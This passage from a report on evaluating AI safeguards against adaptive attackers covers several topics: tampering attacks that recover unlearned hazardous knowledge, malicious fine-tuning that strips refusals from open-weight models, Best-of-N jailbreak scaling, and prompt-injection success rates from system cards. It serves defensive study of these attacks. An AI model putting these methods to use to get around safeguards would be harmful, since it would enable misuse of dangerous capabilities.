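RMU looks like the best method when the tester only reads the model's inner layers, but the worst when the tester alters those layers or trains the model. The last row is the clearest evidence that the knowledge was still there, because the ten examples contained none of the dangerous material and so can't have taught it to the model.

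Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built this idea into a general test. They take a set of unrelated facts that the developer wants to remove and split it at random into T and V. The developer makes the model forget all of them. The attacker then trains the model on T, and the tester measures its accuracy on V. A developer who anticipates this solves

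min over U, max over A, of E[ accuracy on V after attack A, using T, on the unlearned model U(θ) ]

where U is the unlearning method, θ the original model and E the average over random splits. Since nobody could work out the facts in V from those in T, any improvement on V must come from knowledge that the model had kept.

When Llama 3 8B had learned the facts in its original training, 628 questions in T were enough to recover at least 88% of the accuracy on V for all three unlearning methods tested. The 88% is relative to the original model's accuracy after the same training, and it isn't adjusted for guessing. If the original model scored 60% (an invented figure), a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which would count as recovering 42%. A model that recovered 88% would score about 53%, and its lead over guessing would be roughly four fifths of the original's.

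The test gave a different result for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger taught the model some invented birthdays and then made it forget them. For two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35%. Many unlearning benchmarks use facts taught this way, and Deeb and Roger warn that such benchmarks can make unlearning look more robust than it is. Their test can also miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the model, training on T might not bring back V.

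### Resistance to further training

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared the kinds of access on a larger scale. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and attacked the resulting models with five methods that change the prompt and six that tamper with the model's parameters or internal activity. These are the WMDP-Bio scores for four of the methods.

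| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Circuit Breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

If a developer tolerated scores of up to 40% (an invented figure), Circuit Breakers would pass the prompt attacks by 12 points and fail the tampering attacks by 26. Only TAR would pass both, but its model could barely hold a conversation. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of further training, each a single update of the parameters on a small batch of text, can undo leading unlearning methods.

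These tests are also useful for models whose parameters stay private. Further training usually recovered more than the best prompt attack did, so a developer can treat what further training recovers as a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might recover. This pattern is empirical, and there is no proof that it always holds.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, offers an explanation for why so little training is needed. NPO moves the model to a sharp minimum, a point where the knowledge is well hidden but where a small change to the parameters brings it back. More robust methods look for a point where the knowledge stays hidden after the worst small change. In general form, they solve

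min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ L_retain(θ) ]

L_forget is low while the knowledge is hidden, L_retain is low while the model stays useful, and λ balances the two. The method is much like adversarial training for image classifiers, except that the attacker changes the model's parameters by δ instead of changing an image. It only covers changes up to size ρ, and an attacker who trains for longer can make larger ones.

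Newer methods help in limited tests. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested adding a method called BECON to NPO. NPO alone left the model with a WMDP-Bio score of 26%, which rose to 51% after the attacker made three passes through the training examples. With 60 training examples, the score reached 63% for NPO alone and 36% for NPO with BECON. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can easily find more than 60 documents about biology.

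The attacker's choice of training data matters as much as the amount. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), some models seemed robust when the attacker trained only on retained data, but produced most of the forgotten content again when the attacker also had some of the forget set. A developer who tests only with harmless data assumes that attackers won't have any of the dangerous material, which is hard to believe if that material came from published papers.

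Tests of this kind can also become weaker as they become routine. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) evaluates a new method with three attacks from Łucki and colleagues' 2024 study, including training on 10 examples from the forget set or 1,000 from the retained data. These attacks adjust to the new model, but their procedures predate the defense. Łucki and colleagues succeeded partly because they had modified GCG, an attack that had been ineffective against RMU in earlier tests.

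A defense against one kind of tampering may also leave a model open to another. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) examined two safeguards designed to resist attackers who train the model. Simple attacks that need no training raised the rate of harmful answers from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the safeguard and the benchmark. Both safeguards had suppressed harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

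### Never teaching it in the first place

The most resistant models so far never learned the material. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the developers removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks.

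The attacker then trained these models on up to 305 million tokens of biology papers, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that these models withstood more than ten times as much training as the best models protected after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but had no effect on the filtered models, because they had no hidden knowledge to recover. The attacker had to teach them the biology. In the earlier table of filters, this counts as removing one of the attacker's options instead of making it harder to use.

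The attacker can also give the model the information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before each question, the filtered models used it well. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both trained the model and supplied the passages. This failure is less serious than the recovery of knowledge the attacker lacks, because an attacker who already has the right passage may not need much help from a model.

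A claim such as "resists 10,000 steps" is hard to interpret without the size of each step. O'Brien and colleagues used steps of up to 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens per step. If each step instead covered one passage of 512 tokens, to take an invented example, 10,000 steps would cover only a sixty-fourth as much text. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, also matters. Deeb and Roger broke RepNoise, a method meant to make dangerous training ineffective, by trying many learning rates and training lengths.

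Differences like these help explain why published claims often fail under outside testing. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of tamper-resistant models often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have found that the best withstand several hundred. Hossain and colleagues tested how well 21 models keep refusing harmful requests under nine kinds of tampering, searching through 40 settings for each. They counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model, including the five with added defenses, had a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one of these attacks.

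An attack's cost is easier to interpret than its number of steps. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took 17 hours on two H200 processors. At an invented price of $4 per processor-hour, it would cost $136. So even this unusually strong result shows resistance only to an attacker who spends very little.

### An irrevocable first move

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download and change them. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's warning that "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The developer can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one.

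The developer is therefore the leader in an unusually strong sense, since it commits permanently rather than until the next update. Attackers can work in private and use methods invented after the release. Calculating how many rounds of repair a company needs doesn't help here, because the last useful round is the one before the release. Defenses that work only while the model is running, such as a filter on its answers, also fail after the release, because someone with the weights can run the model without them. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in agents, notes that methods of this kind may hide the knowledge without changing what the model has stored.

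A developer can still make the attacker's move itself before releasing the model. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in hacking and biology, giving it access to a web browser for the biology training.

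The order of moves changed some results substantially. On a set of open-ended questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the release version would not have shown what an attacker could do with the model.

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on comparisons with other models. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did slightly better than the company's closed model o3 on one and worse on the rest. In outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. Training it for hacking barely improved its results, which stayed below o3's. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that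 releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already do.

The comparison with open models was cautious in one respect. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated those models' worst case and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered some dangerous biology out of the training data, and nobody tested what would happen if an attacker restored it with further large-scale training. The filtering seems to have been much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on twice as much of that data.

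When developers measure risk against existing models, every release can pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, yet the total risk keeps rising and nobody can withdraw the earlier models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

Few developers have published a test like OpenAI's. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing malicious fine-tuning before release. It also notes that thousands of training steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

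## How much effort must the last mover be given?

An attacker who moves last still has to find the best response. Suppose exactly one of 100 candidate prompts gets past a filter, and it always works. An attacker who knows which one always succeeds. An attacker who has to guess and gets one try succeeds 1% of the time, so an evaluator who allowed one try would report a figure that reflects the number of tries allowed far more than the filter. With 100 tries, the attacker is certain to succeed if it keeps a list of what has failed, but succeeds 63% of the time if it picks at random from all 100 each time.

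### The retry formula

The formula for retries against randomly drawn filters works for any k independent tries with the same chance of success p. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of at least one success in ten tries, 63% in 100 and 99.3% in 500. A company that will tolerate a 5% chance of success for an attacker with 100 tries needs a single-try success rate of about 0.05%.

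Even after a long run of failed attacks, a later attack may have a substantial chance of success. If each try had a probability p = 3/k of succeeding, an attacker would still fail k times in a row about 5% of the time. So 6,000 straight failures rule out, at 95% confidence, only single-try success rates above 0.05%. At that rate, 600 more tries would have a 26% chance of at least one success. Even this calculation assumes that future attackers resemble past ones. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) said that 6,000 failed prompt injections were no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

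### Why real curves differ

Some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half of the requests have a 2% chance of success per try and the other half never succeed. The average is 1%, but 100 tries succeed on only 43% of requests, compared with 63% if every request had a 1% chance, and more tries can never raise that above 50%. For a given average, differences between requests can only lower the success rate over many tries, because extra tries on an easy request add little.

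The retry formula therefore gives an upper limit for an attacker who doesn't learn. The lower limit is the single-try rate, which applies if a few requests always succeed and the rest never do. For example, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an average success rate of 3.77% for instructions hidden in material that GPT-5.6 Sol reads. From that average alone, the rate after 100 tries could be anything from 3.77% to 98%.

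An attacker who learns from failures can exceed the upper limit, as the attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries* did in their second and third rounds. An attacker who sends the same prompt to a system that always gives the same answer falls below it, because only the first try counts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that tries differ only if something random changes the prompt, the model's answer or the defense. It recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of tries, a ratio that ranged from 0.97 to 1.00 in its main experiments.

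### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that relies on many attempts and involves no learning. It takes a forbidden request, randomly scrambles letters, changes capitals and adds noise, and sends new versions until one works or it has sent 10,000. It generates each version without using earlier refusals.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the 159 requests when asked once in plain form. An attack that tried 100 altered versions of each request succeeded on 41% of them, and with 10,000 versions it succeeded on 78%. On GPT-4o, 100 tries cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. Altering the requests helped, since 500 altered versions succeeded 3.5 times as often as 500 plain repeats on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a successful prompt worked again only about 20% of the time, so the attack succeeded mostly through chance variation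 in the model's responses.

Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) after N tries roughly follows a power law:

−log(ASR) = a N^(−b)

A curve through Sonnet's two figures (a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, using natural logarithms) gives 62% at 1,000 tries. If every request had the same chance of success, the 41% at 100 tries would imply 99.5% at 1,000. Hughes and colleagues used only the first 1,000 tries to predict success rates after up to 10,000 tries, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates.

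Later work explained the curve by the differences between requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the single-try chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Averaging the retry formula over this distribution gives, for large N,

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − C N^(−α)

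The constant C depends on the distribution. The exponent α is small when many requests have a close to zero chance of succeeding on each try. With α = 0.3, for example, making ten times as many tries halves the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. From 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method.

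They also found that the best attack depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random alterations did worse than an attack called ADV-LLM on the first try but better by the fifteenth. An evaluator who chose between them by their single-try results would have picked the weaker one for an attacker with 15 tries.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. Biroli's model has fewer nearly impossible requests than the power law implies, so the exponent grows with the number of tries and the remaining requests succeed sooner than a fixed power law predicts. On small open models, fits to at most 100 tries predicted the results at 10,000. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a short test will understate what a patient attacker can do, which might explain why some of Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

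*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that adding an injected prompt changes slow growth in success into exponential growth. Biroli thinks this change could come from the limited size of the test sets, because after enough tries only the hardest few requests remain, and success on a single request follows the plain retry formula. His model doesn't cover attacks such as GCG that improve their prompts from one try to the next.

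### Success by number of attempts in system cards

Developers publish safety results in system cards, but few cards show how attackers' success grows with the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared several developers' documents from spring 2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave prompt-injection results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 on two other tests. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection results.

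Results for three other Claude models show how far off the retry formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a full series for that model, which dates from late 2025. VentureBeat gives figures from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appeared in September.

| Model and test | One attempt | Measured after more attempts | Retry formula |
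|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | 100% |
| Fable 5.1, attacks from past contests | 0.07% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.0% |

The formula works well when successes are rare and attempts are few, but badly after 100 or more attempts. The results for Opus 4.6 also show that one number can't describe a model. It resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but when it controlled a computer, its safeguards reduced the 78.6% only to 57.1%.

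The September card has the most informative example. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The results below are with the models' reasoning switched on. The probes are an extra safeguard that checks incoming material for injections.

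| Model | Original Shade, attempts | Original Shade, scenarios | Stronger Shade, attempts | Stronger Shade, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 with probes | 2.1% | 18 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with probes | 0.4% | 11 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |

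If an operator tolerated 5% (an invented figure), Opus 5 without probes would have a margin of +2 points counted by attempt and −63 counted by scenario. Against the stronger attacker, the margin by attempt falls to −86 points. Both attackers had 200 attempts, so the attempt budget leaves out the effort of preparing the attack. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the original Shade, but the stronger attacker's extra training reversed that order.

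When a safety classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. All the successful attacks in Fable 5.1's rows without probes came through Opus 4.8, so they show a weakness in the product rather than in Fable 5.1 itself.

Anthropic calls these tests deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are targeting, and each repeated attempt makes detection more likely. These are fair reasons to expect lower rates in practice, but the card doesn't show how much lower.

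### Hours of expert work

Evaluators can also measure effort by the time an expert needs. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that, in tests from May 2024, AISI got harmful answers from four models 90% to 100% of the time by repeating basic attacks five times, which took little expertise.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The later one required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours of work, about 40 times as much effort.

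The improvement was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight systems were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. UK AISI found that how well a model resisted attacks depended on how much work the developer had put into the safeguards, and had almost no relationship to how capable the model was.

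A comparison of two systems is weak evidence for a trend, and the time to find a jailbreak depends partly on luck. Also, only the first attacker has to spend the seven hours. The 10-minute result was so low because someone had already published the attack, and someone could publish the seven-hour attack too.

A test that ends without a jailbreak gives only a lower bound on the effort needed to find one. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test Fable 5.1. The testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make the model reproduce attacks on known software flaws. They found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they got a complete working attack by combining its answers to harmless-looking requests with help from a weaker model. If testers were equally likely to find a universal jailbreak in any hour, 74 hours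 without one would rule out only an average search time below about 25 hours, at 95% confidence.

### Broken, or expensive to break?

Nasr and colleagues don't count a defense as secure if a day of ordinary computing can break it, so a defense broken in seven hours of expert work fails their standard, as does one broken in 10 minutes. For a defense that relies on computation to count as secure, breaking it must take more than current technology can deliver.

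UK AISI argues that delay has value in itself. The cost of building a model with a given capability falls over time, so dangerous capabilities will eventually become available without safeguards. Strong safeguards on the most capable models create what it calls an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare. Safeguards that take experts many hours to jailbreak could still stop most novices during that period.

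The two sides agree that attackers can break the defenses, but disagree about whether anyone can know the attackers' budgets well enough to rely on them. A filter that makes attacks less likely to succeed is far more useful when failures are expensive. If each try succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars, an attacker who keeps trying needs 1/p tries on average, so a success costs about c/p. In an invented example with queries at one cent each, a filter that lowers p from 10% to 1% raises the cost of a success from 10 cents to $1, which will deter nobody. If every failed try also carries a 5% risk of losing a $20 account, the same filter raises the cost from about $9 to $100.

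Assuming ample resources suits decisions that nobody can reverse or that a single success could ruin:

- A developer releasing a model's weights can't know who will attack them or for how long.
- An operator may want an agent to send payments or delete files. Willison advises against deploying any system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, even though training has made such attacks much harder.
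- A researcher claiming that a new defense works is making a claim about attackers in general.

Measuring the effort an attack takes is better than a pass/fail result for a company that runs its own model and can ban accounts and patch weaknesses, provided each successful attack does limited harm. It also helps in choosing between two products or deciding whether another filter is worth the money. If systems were graded only "secure" or "broken", every system AISI tested would get the same grade, and the results would not show a fortyfold improvement.

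The strict standard can also lead to odd decisions when officials apply it to a single weakness. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, one alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Since universal jailbreaks existed for other leading models, a narrow one is weak grounds for singling out a product. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities and by three measures of reach or effort: how many tasks they work on, how much work it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain them.

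### When attackers get cheaper

Human hours are a poor measure of effort if software can do the work, as it did in AISI's automated jailbreaking and FAR.AI's tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that the seven expert hours cost $1,050, that an AI attacker can do the same work for the same price today, and that its price falls tenfold each year. Within four months the attack would cost less than $500, so a company that relies on attackers spending no more than that would lose its margin. At that rate, falling prices would cancel a fortyfold rise in the effort required in about 19 months, even if the safeguard never got weaker.

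Calendar time can shrink even faster. Best-of-N tries don't depend on each other, so an attacker with 100 accounts could finish seven hours of them in about four minutes. An attacker who learns from each reply has to wait for it before trying again, so extra accounts help less.

A limit on attempts per account, an identity check or a ban after suspicious queries hinders an attacker about as much whether a person or a machine writes the queries, unless AI also makes accounts easier to obtain. So as AI gets cheaper, a margin that depends on how many tries the company allows should last longer than one that depends on the price of the attacker's labor. But these measures protect only against attackers who need an account.

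Developers can use automated attackers too. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI trained one, called GPT-Red, through self-play. Anthropic uses a model without safety training to play the role of a human attacker. This model can make up to 400 calls to the system and return to an earlier point in the conversation. Developers can run such attackers before a release and fix the weaknesses they find, but they have to keep improving the attackers. Opus 5 lost its margin in the coding test because Gray Swan trained Shade for longer on more varied attacks.

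## Which order should an evaluation assume, and how should it report the margin?

Evaluators have to choose how many attempts an attacker gets, which side moves last, and what that side has seen. They can base most of these choices on facts about how the system will be used. Five questions cover the important facts.

1. Which choices are permanent? A side that can't take its choice back is the leader, because the other side can respond to it for as long as it likes.
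2. Which side can update faster? If both sides can change their choices, the slower one is in effect the leader.
3. What can each side observe before it acts? Someone who acts later without having seen anything hasn't moved last. An attacker who can buy the product and rehearse on it has seen a lot.
4. How many attempts can an attacker make before somebody stops them? The answer sets the attempt budget.
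5. Can anyone undo the harm? If so, a quick response by the defender may count in its favor. If not, the evaluator should measure the attacker's success before any response.

The answers apply to a particular deployment, and one model can have several. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends that developers assess safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model, because the safeguards can differ between platforms and levels of access.

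### Four deployments

| | Hosted chatbot | Agent that reads web pages | Text watermark | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent choices | Replies already sent | Actions such as payments | The mark in a copied text | The released parameters |
| Faster side | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker |
| What the attacker sees | Every reply | A public copy of the agent, but perhaps not the outcome | Marked texts, but usually not the detector | Everything |
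| Attempts | Until a ban | One per visit to the planted page | Unlimited, but hard to check | Unlimited |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Sometimes | Rarely | Partly | No |

For a hosted chatbot, the evaluator should keep the current safeguard fixed and let testers adapt to it, since users can reword a prompt in seconds while an update takes hours or days. The attempt budget is the number of tries an account gets before a ban, multiplied by the number of accounts an attacker could plausibly open. If the company can tolerate the harm for a few days, the evaluator can add a second test after the company has patched the attacks from the first, and should again let testers adapt to the patched version.

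If an agent reads web pages, an attacker who can first practice on a public copy of the agent still moves last. A planted page may also give the attacker far more attempts than they make by hand. If an injection works on 0.1% of visits and 5,000 agents read the page (both figures invented), the attacker can expect five successes, and no account gets banned for the 4,995 failures. For an internal agent that outsiders can't query or copy, a single prepared attack without feedback may be a fair test.

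For a text watermark, the test should fix the watermark and the detector before the attacker edits the text, since the provider rarely knows how someone edited a text. If the provider offers a public detector, the attacker can keep rewording the text until the detector no longer flags it, so the test should allow repeated attempts and give the attacker the detector's result after each one.

For an open-weight model, every answer favors the attacker. An evaluation should let testers train the model and use any method they like. Only money, computation and skill limit a real attacker, so the evaluation should report those limits.

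If an answer is uncertain, the evaluator can test the case that is worse for the defender. If the margin is still positive, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision.

### Worst-case and expected-harm testing

The five questions don't determine which attackers matter. Worst-case testing measures how often the most capable attacker in the threat model succeeds. Expected-harm testing estimates the total harm from all likely attackers, based on how many there are, how often they succeed and how much harm each success does.

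Government guidance includes both approaches. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, asks developers to estimate the likelihood and impact of each kind of misuse, counting only the risk that the model adds beyond existing tools. It also asks them to have a red team, testers who play the attacker, try to get past the safeguards. The hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* combines the two approaches by using a red team to estimate how much effort an attacker needs, then putting that estimate into a model of the resulting risk.

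An invented example shows how the approaches can disagree about two filters.

| | Attackers per month | Harm per success | Success rate against filter A | Success rate against filter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual attackers | 1,000 | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| Skilled attackers | 2 | 100 | 90% | 40% |

Worst-case testing favors filter B, because skilled attackers beat it less often. With two skilled attackers per month, B also has slightly lower expected harm, at 100 + 80 = 180 compared with 20 + 180 = 200 for A. With only one, the totals are 110 for A and 140 for B, so A is better. The company is unlikely to know which case it faces.

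A company that cares mainly about average harm still has to find out what a skilled attacker can do, because calculating expected harm requires the 90% and the 40%, which only an adaptive test can measure. If the company tested filter A on copied prompts and assumed that the 2% applied to everyone, it would calculate an expected harm of 24 instead of 200.

Rando and colleagues accept that complex and partly secret safeguards have protected users, but they warn that secrecy prevents rigorous adaptive tests. They also warn that fewer failures on average don't imply better security in the worst case, where they saw hardly any improvement as of 2025.

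An average over tasks can also hide the successes that matter most. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, attacked an agent on five tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57%. The attacks often made the agent run a malicious program and much less often made it steal files, but either could be very damaging. An operator could set a separate tolerated success rate for each task, close to zero for those where even one success would be unacceptable.

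### Security games

Expected-harm testing usually treats the attackers' targets as given, but attackers may prefer whatever the defender guards least. Stackelberg security games model this choice. The defender has too few resources to protect every target and commits to a random schedule. The attacker knows the schedule's probabilities, but not which targets are protected that day, and picks one target. For each target, the defender and the attacker each have one payoff if it is protected and another if it isn't.

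*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these games to decide where to spend limited effort on AI safety. Los Angeles International Airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service have used such games to schedule patrols, and Kim and colleagues cite savings of more than $100 million for the US government.

Suppose a company has one inspector for two channels, such as an agent's payments and its emails. An attack does a harm of 4 on the first channel or 1 on the second if the inspector is on the other channel, and no harm if the inspector is there. If the inspector covers the first channel with probability p, the expected loss is 4(1 − p) from an attack on the first channel and p from an attack on the second. The worst case is lowest where the two are equal:

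4(1 − p) = p, so p = 0.8

| Inspector's plan (invented) | Loss if attackers choose channel 1 | Loss if attackers choose channel 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always channel 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always channel 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Channel 1 half the time | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Channel 1 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

As with the random choice between two filters, the company can publish the 80% figure but must hide each day's draw. If attackers can see where the inspector is, the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, which is worse than always covering the first channel.

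Kim and colleagues suggest assigning reviewers to areas such as coding, medicine and law in this way. Within each area, the reviewers would use ordinary methods such as red-teaming. The "attacker" can be a person looking for a lightly tested area, or a cautious assumption that failures will occur wherever nobody looked.

Kim and colleagues also apply the idea to people who corrupt a model's training data. These attackers act first in time, since the company can check the data after receiving it. But the company usually sets its rules for checking beforehand, and people who supply the data may learn which samples get checked. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the company as the leader. They call this assumption conservative, because a rule that works when attackers know part of it is likely to work when they know less.

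The main objection is that someone has to guess the payoffs. If the second channel's true harm is 3 instead of 1, the 80% plan allows a loss of 2.4. The best plan would cover the first channel 57% of the time and limit the loss to 1.71. The 80% plan is still better than always covering the first channel, which would allow a loss of 3. Leaving a channel off the list can be worse, because the schedule would never cover it.

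Airports have a fairly stable list of targets, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that language models have an open-ended range of tasks, that failures can be subtle or delayed, and that the payoffs may change quickly. Their paper is a proposal without experiments, so it doesn't show whether security games would allocate reviewers better than an experienced manager would.

### Deterring the attacker

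In the inspector example, attackers always attack something. Majumdar and Chavan, whose repair guarantee specifies how many rounds of testing a company needs, also model an attacker who may choose not to attack. The company commits to its security spending, and the attacker then chooses how much effort to make.

The two sides race to find a weakness. The company finds it at rate m, and an attacker who makes effort a finds it at rate ra, so the attacker wins with probability ra/(ra + m). After winning, the attacker gains v per unit of time until the company repairs the damage, which takes 1/μ on average. Each unit of effort costs c, so the attacker's expected payoff is

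(v/μ) · ra/(ra + m) − ca

The first small amount of effort gains vr/(mμ) per unit, and further effort gains less. If even the first bit isn't worth its cost, the attacker makes no effort at all. The company therefore deters the attacker when

mμ ≥ vr/c

In Majumdar and Chavan's main numerical example, v is 4 and the other four quantities are 1. The threshold is 4 but mμ is only 1, so the attacker takes part and wins half the time. If the company doubles both its rate of finding weaknesses and its rate of repairing damage, mμ reaches 4 and the attacker gives up.

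Deterrence can cost more than it saves. Suppose the company loses 8 per unit of time while an attack lasts, and pays 1.5 to raise m by one and 2 to raise μ by one. Majumdar and Chavan's formulas then give these results:

| Company's plan | Spending | Expected loss from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Cheapest plan that deters the attacker | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |
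| Plan with the lowest total | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |

Under the plan with the lowest total, the attacker still succeeds a third of the time. In the model, attackers may at first try harder when the company gets better at finding weaknesses, but their chance of success never rises. More attempted attacks therefore don't prove that a defense is getting worse.

Majumdar and Chavan call their numbers "illustrative rather than calibrated", and the result is sensitive to them. If the company builds the cheapest deterrent but a successful attack is worth twice as much as it assumed, the attacker still attacks and succeeds 29% of the time. The model also assumes that the attacker's gains stop when the company makes its repair. That may be reasonable for a hijacked account, but not for a stolen file, which the thief can still use after the repair.

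Since the payoffs are so uncertain, an evaluator shouldn't lower a measured attack success rate to account for deterrence. The company can separately report any evidence of deterrence, such as records of past misuse.

### Changing one condition at a time

The cleanest way to find out how much of an evaluation's result comes from the order of moves is to change the order and keep everything else the same. *Adversarial Clustering* (Wei, Xi and Kantarcioglu, 2018) does this in a simulation. Normal data form one cluster and attack data form another. The attacker disguises the attack data by moving them toward the normal cluster, but the data lose value the further they move. The defender draws a boundary around the center of the normal cluster and accepts only what is inside. The defender's loss from accepting an attack is 20 times the loss from rejecting a normal item, and each side fully knows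 the other's options and goals.

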